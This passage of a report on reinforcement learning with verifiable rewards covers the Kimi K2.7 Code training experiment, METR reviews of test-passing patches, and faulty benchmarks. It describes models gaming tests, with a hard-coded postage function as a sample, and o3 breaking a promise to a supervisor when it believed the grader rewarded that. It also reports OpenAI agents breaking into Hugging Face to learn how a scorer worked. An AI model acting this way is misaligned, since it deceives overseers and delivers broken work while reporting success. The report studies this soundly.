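OpenAI describes the order of work more explicitly for some earlier results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices of Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI says that its disproof of a conjecture about distances between points in the plane came from a general-purpose reasoning model, without a harness built to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked that proof. In these cases,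 a model found the central argument without the kind of scored search that AlphaEvolve runs.

Checking a result after its discovery is still valuable, particularly when a model produces more proofs than people can read. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from an internal model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that there were hundreds of results, about a third of them with formal proofs. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

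Formal checking used to be too slow to help much during research, because experts had to translate proofs by hand. Quanta Magazine reports that AI changed this in the summer of 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that a large group of agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, the company could do the same work in 30 hours. Another company, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. At this speed, a model can have an argument checked while still working on the problem, and revise the argument if the check finds errors.

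## Training a coding agent on tests: the Kimi K2.7 Code experiment

AlphaEvolve uses a verifier's scores to select programs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers use such scores to update the model itself, so training on many bugs with tests may make the model better at fixing bugs without tests.

### Why code suits reinforcement learning

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. People can also make a task easier to verify, for example by writing tests for a program. Checking a program by reading it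 is slow, but a computer can use good tests to check any number of attempts at it.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training, and software tests meet most of them:

| Condition | How well software tests meet it |
|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Well, if the request is precise |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually, though large test suites take longer |
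| Many solutions can be checked at once | Well, because each check can run on its own computer |
| The score closely reflects quality | Only as far as the tests cover the request |
| Solutions can be ranked | Well, by the share of tests passed |

Another advantage of code is that software can reset the environment, which it can't do for a conversation with a real customer. A harness can put a repository in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and discard the container after each attempt. Eight attempts can then start from the same files, even if one of them deletes everything.

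Wei's evidence for the general claim is weaker than the case for code. He points out that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to verify. But he notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so this sample leaves out most of the cases that could contradict him. Easy verification also isn't enough on its own, because a model can learn from a verifier only if some of its attempts score better than others.

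### Forerunners in 2025

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model with simple checks on its answers. For mathematics, software compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming contests it ran the model's program on a set of tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each question during training. A version that had not first imitated worked examples improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME. However, the model answered in a single reply, and the journal version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lists its inability to use tools as a limitation.

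*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, applied the method to real repositories. Running the tests of so many projects would have taken a lot of computation, and most had no environment ready to run them in. The team therefore scored each patch from 0 to 1 by how closely its text matched the programmers' patch, and gave −1 for an invalid format. The resulting model, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Its pipeline, similar to Agentless, generated 500 patches per issue and submitted one.

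Similarity to the correct patch is a poor measure of whether a patch works. If the right repair is to change "<" to "<=", a patch that leaves out the equals sign is almost identical to the correct one but useless, while a correct repair written differently gets a low score. Later projects ran the code instead. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used execution results as its reward, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) built executable environments on a very large scale. Training in those environments raised one Qwen3 model from about 32% to 42.0% on a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages.

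### The tasks and the reward

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used far fewer tasks, but experts had written each one. All three work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They started from Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model that anyone can download and that was already a specialised coding agent. Its developer, Moonshot AI, reports on the page *Kimi K2.7 Code* that the model scored 62.0 on the company's in-house coding test, compared with 50.9 for its predecessor. The experiment therefore measures what further training adds to a capable agent.

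The training set had 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to make a specific change to a real repository. The request specified edge cases, output formats and what had to stay the same. Fail-to-pass tests checked the requested change, and pass-to-pass tests checked existing behaviour. In the other 700, the agent had to produce a result in a command-line environment, and an expert-written program checked it against a list of criteria. The agent never saw a reference solution or the checks for the requested work, so it had to decide how to test what it had done.

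The reward for a repository task was:

```
if any test of existing behaviour fails:
    reward = 0
else:
    reward = requested checks passed / all requested checks
```

A rollout that meets 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25. One that meets all 12 but breaks one of 100 old tests scores 0. Without this rule, the agent could raise its reward by adding a new feature that breaks an old one. The command-line tasks had no tests of existing behaviour, so the reward was the share of criteria met.

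### The advantage calculation

A reward of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. The training algorithm therefore compares each rollout with other attempts at the same task. Mehta and colleagues ran eight rollouts per task and calculated an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group

In an invented group of eight, for a task with 12 requested checks, the calculation could look like this:

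| Rollouts | Requested checks passed | Existing behaviour | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 of 12 | Intact | 0.75 | +1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 6 of 12 | Intact | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 of 12 | Intact | 0.25 | −1 |
| 8 | 12 of 12 | One old test fails | 0 | −2 |

The rewards add up to 4, so the mean is 0.5. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.5, so their average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The first three rollouts get a positive advantage without finishing the task, while rollout 8 built the whole feature and gets the lowest advantage.

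The algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For each rollout of n tokens, it calculates

s = (new probability of the rollout / old probability)^(1/n)

and adjusts the parameters to increase the average of s × advantage. Once s has moved slightly away from 1 in the desired direction, pushing it further brings no more benefit, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. The calculation covers only the tokens that the model wrote, not the results that tools returned.

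Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a pointless command in a good rollout also becomes a little more likely. Over many rollouts, useful actions should appear more often in the better attempts, while pointless ones should appear about equally often in better and worse attempts.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences matter. Suppose seven rollouts pass 11 of 12 checks, one passes all 12, and none breaks an old test. The complete rollout scores only 0.083 more, but it gets an advantage of about +2.6, while each of the others gets about −0.4. The advantages would be the same if the others had passed no checks. This kind of training can therefore strongly push the model to meet the last missing requirement, which decides whether the work counts as finished.

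The run took 108 steps, each with 16 tasks and 128 rollouts, for about 13,800 rollouts in total. The agent went through the task set about once. Mehta and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid of parameters, an adapter of the size they used adds about 1.6% more.

### Why all-or-nothing rewards often teach nothing

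If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. With a reward of 1 for complete success and 0 for anything else, this happens whenever all eight succeed or all eight fail. If each rollout succeeds with probability q, the chance of that is q^8 + (1 − q)^8:

| Success rate per rollout | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
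| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

Harder tasks waste more computation. Very easy tasks waste it too, and at a 90% success rate the wasted share is also 43%. One remedy is to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. *SWE-Universe*, which used a pass-or-fail reward, first ran the untrained model and removed tasks that were too easy or too hard.

Partial credit also lets a model learn from hard tasks. All eight rollouts in the invented group failed, so the model would have learned nothing from an all-or-nothing reward, but partial credit ranked them. It doesn't help if all eight rollouts break an old test or pass the same share of checks. It can also weight requirements unevenly, because one requirement may have a single test and another sixteen. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second model with an all-or-nothing reward, so their experiment doesn't show how much partial credit contributed.

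### Results on six benchmarks

Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks, and none of the training tasks came from or overlapped with them. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench whose fixes span several files. DeepSWE tasks require adding new features, and the reference solutions add 668 lines on average. SWE-Marathon tasks require building complete systems, some of which would take an expert up to 400 hours by the benchmark's own estimates.

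The other three are versions of Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent a difficult task and a command line in a container. Version 2.1 covers software engineering, system administration, scientific computing, security and data science. Version 3, from July 2026, has harder and longer tasks, including some on hardware and media, and gives the agent open internet access. Version 4, released a month later, removed eight of those tasks and corrected 19.

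| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
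| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

The trained agent scored higher on every benchmark and also needed fewer steps. On DeepSWE, the median number of steps fell from 150 to 98. The agent also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, which ran in harnesses it had not used in this training, so it had not only adapted to one set of tools.

Several of the individual gains are uncertain. The largest, on SWE-Marathon, is a rise from one solved task to five. On Terminal-Bench 3, Mehta and colleagues excluded eight of the trained model's runs because the harness had caused them to fail. Counting them as failures would lower the model's score to 10.8%. The combined results are much harder to explain by chance. The average gain across the benchmarks is 7.0 points, with a confidence interval of 3.0 to 11.0. This average excludes Terminal-Bench 3 because version 4 contains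 most of the same tasks.

Two of the "before" scores come from outside sources. For DeepSWE, Mehta and colleagues used the 31.0% on the public leaderboard, although their own run of the original model scored 26.5%. Using the higher figure made their gain look smaller. But two measurements of the same model in the same harness can evidently differ by more than four points. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, they relied entirely on the 67.4% measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If that score were too low by the same amount, the gain would still be about 10 points.

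The more serious limitation is that the team trained the model only once. The confidence intervals reflect chance variation in the test results, but not how much the model might have differed if the team had repeated the training. The team also didn't train the same model on cheaper tasks, such as those collected from GitHub by software. The experiment therefore can't show that expert-written tasks are worth their price, a question in which Surge AI has a commercial interest.

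### What changed in the agent's work

Mehta and colleagues also compared what the two models did on the same tasks, mainly ones that only the trained model solved. They describe four changes.

The trained agent was better at carrying out every part of a request. One task listed 20 requirements for FastAPI, a Python library for web services. The eighteenth was that two functions belong to a particular object. The original model wrote both functions correctly but put them elsewhere in the file, so it failed the 16 of 137 tests that checked for them on the object. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137.

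The trained model also chose better tests. One task involved default values in function definitions, and the request covered functions with and without names. The original model's code worked only for functions without names, but it passed all the model's tests because they covered only that case. The trained model first tested the named-function example from the request, then several other forms.

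On a website whose pages shifted around as they loaded, the original model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components it should have kept. The trained model noted what had to stay before it started editing. On DeepSWE, however, 84% of the original model's failed runs broke no existing behaviour, so this kind of mistake can explain only a minority of its failures there.

The last change was in how the model tested its work when it had nothing to check it against. In a physics simulation, the original model wrongly treated a two-dimensional problem as one-dimensional. It built its test data on the same assumption, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake. The trained model picked a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and checked whether its program recovered that solution. This exposed an error, which it fixed before submitting. When it had to write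 a decompressor but had no compressed files to test it on, it wrote a compressor first.

Each of these habits would have earned higher rewards in training, which makes the explanation plausible. But Mehta and colleagues chose examples in which the trained model had succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often its habits changed or whether it also acquired bad ones. A model can also learn from rewards to pass the tests without doing the work properly.

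### New ability or greater reliability

A model may score higher after training because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more consistently solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after training. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Its average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

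Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The original models also gave a high probability to the solutions that the trained ones produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more likely to find some solutions they could already produce, and unable to find some others. They suggested that agents that interact with an environment over many steps might escape this limit.

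In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) recorded which questions each model solved at least once in up to 16,384 attempts. They mainly tested ProRL, a small model whose developers had argued that long reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning. One version solved 48 questions that the original model had not, but failed 175 that the original had solved. On a set of graph-colouring puzzles, training raised accuracy with a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both solved every puzzle when they had 2,048 attempts. Most users would consider the single-attempt result a huge improvement, but the result with 2,048 attempts suggests that the original model already had the ability.

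Some evidence points the other way. Larger models in the same study lost very few questions, and ProRL kept its lead on some puzzles at every number of attempts tested. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that another team found training did extend a model's ability when they counted only answers with correct reasoning. Checking the reasoning matters because a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number.

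Studies of agents have found more evidence that training adds new abilities, as Yue and colleagues had expected, but they use fewer attempts. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to use a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions where the model had to search once to learn what to search for next. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 questions and the original solved 77, although the original was slightly ahead with one attempt. The trained model solved five questions that the original had missed, but failed one that the original had solved. If each of these six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift towards strategies that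 the original model already had.

In *KARL* (2026), an agent based on GLM 4.5 Air did better with two attempts after training than with sixteen before. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained a coding agent to imitate selected rollouts and then rewarded it for correct patches. On 270 held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, the second stage raised pass@1 from 35.2% to 39.6% and pass@8 from 51.1% to 56.7%, so the gain was no smaller with eight attempts than with one. But in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the original models often needed far more than sixteen attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

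Results from November 2026 have not settled the matter. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but reduced its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, which raised its pass@1 and also increased its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still concluded that training had only made the model more reliable, because it could solve nearly all the problems beforehand.

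Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models learned single skills by imitation and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. For long tasks, the distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable has little practical meaning, because errors add up. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time finishes about once in 70,000 attempts, while one that gets them right 98% of the time finishes in 36% of attempts. The first agent would seem unable to do the task in any practical number of attempts, even though the second only carries out the same steps more reliably.

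The Kimi experiment fits the reliability reading better. In the team's own test of the original model on DeepSWE, 83 runs failed, and the median failed run still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. A model that lacked the necessary knowledge would probably have failed many more of them. In the FastAPI task, the original model wrote both functions, and its only mistake was putting them in the wrong place. Mehta and colleagues likewise conclude that the model mainly learned "a way of finishing work".

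The near-misses don't prove this, because the few tests that a run fails may cover the hardest part of the task. They also come from a single benchmark. The original model passed 1 of 74 tasks on Terminal-Bench 3 and none of 66 on Terminal-Bench 4, and Mehta and colleagues don't report how close its failures came to passing. They ran each model only once per task. Running the original model a few hundred times on the tasks that only the trained model solved would show whether it could already solve them occasionally.

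## When the tests pass and the work is still wrong

Nearly all the coding scores so far, including those of the trained Kimi agent, count a task as solved when the tests pass. In software projects, the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, read each pull request and may reject it even if it passes every test. METR has compared the two standards twice.

### What reviewers found in code that passed

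METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from the trial in which AI had slowed experienced developers down. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. One was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. Without seeing the developers' tests, the agent passed them in 38% of its runs (confidence interval 19% to 57%). METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

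| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Number of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 2 |

Apart from faults in the core function, problems were about as common in pull requests that passed the tests as in those that failed. Four is a very small sample, but it suggests that passing revealed little about the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request acceptable, about a third of the time the original work had taken. But the reviewers were not maintainers of these projects, and both projects have higher standards than much everyday software.

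METR (2026) then ran a larger study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 tasks. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

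After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. Without it, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. The tests should have caught the last two. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. GPT-5 wrote code of clearly lower quality than Anthropic's models did.

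METR also calculated time horizons from the same reviews:

| Model | Patches that passed, out of 95 tasks | 50% time horizon by the tests | 50% time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

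Each horizon is a rough estimate because METR had to extrapolate beyond the lengths of most of the tasks, but the difference between the two columns is large.

Each model in the study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work, so the study doesn't show that these models were unable to write acceptable code. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results don't measure how often maintainers would accept the work of current models.

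### Two ways for a verifier to fail

A verifier can fail to check something that matters. Suppose a company asks an agent to add a "forgot my password" feature to its website. The tests check that the user receives a link by email and can choose a new password. The agent implements both steps without gaming the tests, but the link never expires, so anyone who finds the old email can take over the account. The feature still passes because no test checks whether the link expires.

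A verifier can also accept work from an agent that hasn't done the task at all. Suppose the task is to calculate postage from a table of rates, and the agent can see that the tests try parcels of 1, 5 and 20 kilograms. It could write this:

```python
def postage(kg):
    if kg == 1:
        return 4
    if kg == 5:
        return 9
    if kg == 20:
        return 25
```

This passes all three tests and returns nothing for a parcel of 2 kilograms.

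Both kinds of failure become more serious when the verifier supplies the reward in training. In the password example, attempts with and without an expiry date earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the model to add one. In the postage example, training can teach the wrong behaviour. If seven honest attempts each pass two of the three tests and the fake passes all three, the fake gets a large positive advantage and the honest attempts get a negative one.

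*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that this problem grows as models improve. Tests only approximate what people want, and a more capable model finds more of the places where the two differ. The team expects no fixed set of checks to remain adequate, so developers would have to keep improving the checks along with the model.

### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. One way to measure this is to set tasks that nobody can pass honestly, so every pass is evidence of cheating. *Truthgate* (2026) describes one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose tasks frontier models often passed, especially those adapted from SWE-bench. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, on programming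 problems where cheating was easy.

Another approach compares an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on tests it can't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to a complete operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine the same features as a real user would. The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking. But an agent that honestly builds each feature may still fail to make them work together, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not in itself evidence of cheating.

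A larger concern is that reward hacking could change how a model behaves on other tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of reward hacking in coding environments the company used for training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the study as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more in situations unlike those in training. The proposed explanation is that the model starts to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from completing the task.

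This is difficult to detect, because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do what its developers want behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two aims by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

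The team did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of the same reinforcement learning run:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. To test whether later versions simply respond more strongly to any documents they have read, the researchers used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, and tried different pairs of authorities. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set it against users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership.

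The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in which the models learned to cheat the tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run without safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. Most of the tasks were also short. But the result is a reason to doubt that more training on tests will by itself produce a model that does the work the tests are meant to check.

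In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. This is consistent with models paying close attention to their grader. But the investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, so it can't establish that training rewards caused the behaviour.

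### Benchmarks with faulty tests and leaked answers

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave this as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. From the benchmark's 500 tasks, the company picked 138 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

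Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one pylint task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue did not specify a name, so a working solution that used another name failed. Other tests covered work outside the task description. A SymPy task described one bug, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, since the audit didn't cover the others. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had considered likely. The Qwen team saw a similar pattern in training data, where tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. A low success rate may therefore be a sign of a faulty task as well as a hard one.

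These flaws also affect METR's 2026 comparison, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit suggests that the true rate is higher. But even if 16% of the models' patches were correct but rejected by faulty tests, and maintainers would have merged these as often as they merged passing patches, METR's 24-point gap would shrink by less than 10 points.

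OpenAI's other reason was that the answers had leaked. SWE-bench uses public code, which developers also use to train models. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about the tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some original fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

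OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others accept incomplete work. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with that score fails only a fifth of the tasks, so it must pass some of the broken ones. Weak tests and copying can each explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

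These problems affect absolute scores more than comparisons of two agents on the same tasks, such as the agent before and after the Kimi training, because both agents face the same faulty tests. Comparisons can still mislead if one agent has memorised more of the answers or is better at finding them.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Hiding the tests makes the postage trick much harder, because the agent doesn't know which parcels the tests use. In METR's 2025 study, where the agent never saw the tests, the reviewers found no code written just to satisfy them. In several runs, however, the agent found the original developer's solution on GitHub, and METR had to exclude those runs. As in the password example, hidden tests also can't catch a fault that nobody wrote a test for.

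Penalties for breaking existing behaviour address one omission. Mehta and colleagues used such a penalty in the Kimi experiment but didn't measure its effect separately. SWE-bench has a similar rule, yet METR's maintainers still found patches that passed every test but damaged other code. These penalties only catch damage that the project's existing tests can detect.

People can write criteria for qualities that are hard to test. In 2025, METR used five categories of problems to review pull requests and found at least three problems in every one, including those that passed the tests. The Qwen team had a model score websites against separate criteria for function, appearance, layout and ease of use. When the judge only read the code, models could raise their scores by writing longer code. A judge that opened the site in a browser and tried it was harder to fool. OpenAI now wants experienced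 developers to write new benchmarks from scratch, and points to its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. It acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

Review by other models is cheaper and sometimes works well. Gabor and colleagues found that a model acting as judge was very good at recognising clear cases of reward hacking, and that adding hidden tests helped little. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a process led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. The largest difference was in tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents' process. Model reviewers may therefore be weakest at noticing what is missing, which is also the main weakness of tests.

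The Qwen team used model review in training. One judge removed tasks with unclear requests or mismatched tests, and a monitor watched how the agent reached its solutions. The monitor was needed because some cheating paid off. In an earlier analysis of training runs, attempts that retrieved an existing solution succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The judge and monitor together had a large effect on three versions of SWE-bench:

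| | Without judge and monitor | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by cheating | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Solved legitimately | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Someone who looked only at the total would have preferred the worse model. These figures depend on how well the team could recognise cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as legitimate work.

However, a model judge is also a verifier, and a model in training can learn to get wrong work past it. The Qwen team considers model judges vulnerable to this as the models they check become stronger. Developers can also fix or remove training environments that reward cheating. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to do so, but that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

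### How far verifiable feedback explains progress in coding

Karpathy and Willison named verifiable rewards as a reason for the rapid progress of coding agents. METR's reviews suggest that some of this progress was only in passing tests. But the share of patches that maintainers would merge also rose from 2024 to 2025, so the models did become more useful. METR estimated that this share grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimated difference fell to 4.1 points when METR included only the models that had been the best available at their release.

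Rewarding models for passing tests could plausibly explain improvement in what tests measure, which is mostly whether the code works, but it can't easily explain the differences in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet the maintainers had many more complaints about the quality of GPT-5's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced about as many passing patches as Claude Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in quality. A reward based only on tests gives a model no direct reason to write readable code, so Anthropic may have trained for quality in some other way, or its models may have picked it up while learning other skills. METR's data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

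## From mathematics and code to open-ended conversation

Software tests can check a model's code, although they miss many errors. For most of what people ask a chatbot, such as planning a holiday or softening an angry email, no program can check the answer. Developers can train a model on such requests with a reward model, which estimates how much people would like each reply. They can also train it on mathematics, where a verifier can check the answers, and hope that the improvement carries over to conversation.

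### Separating the questions from the scoring

Comparing one model of each kind doesn't show what caused any difference between them, because both the training questions and the scoring differ. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They started each run from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet had the usual training as an assistant. Every run used 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and took about three hours on eight graphics processors. The prompts came from three sources:

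- Mathematics: competition problems with known answers.
- Web: questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering.
- Chat: open-ended requests with no known answer, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

For mathematics, the verifier was a simple rule that gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. For the web questions, a small language model compared the final answer with the known one. The reward model scored the whole reply without being given a known answer.

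Two of the tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measured conversation. In both, another language model compares each reply with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. The AlpacaEval score also corrects for reply length.

| Training prompts and scorer | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
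| None (original model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
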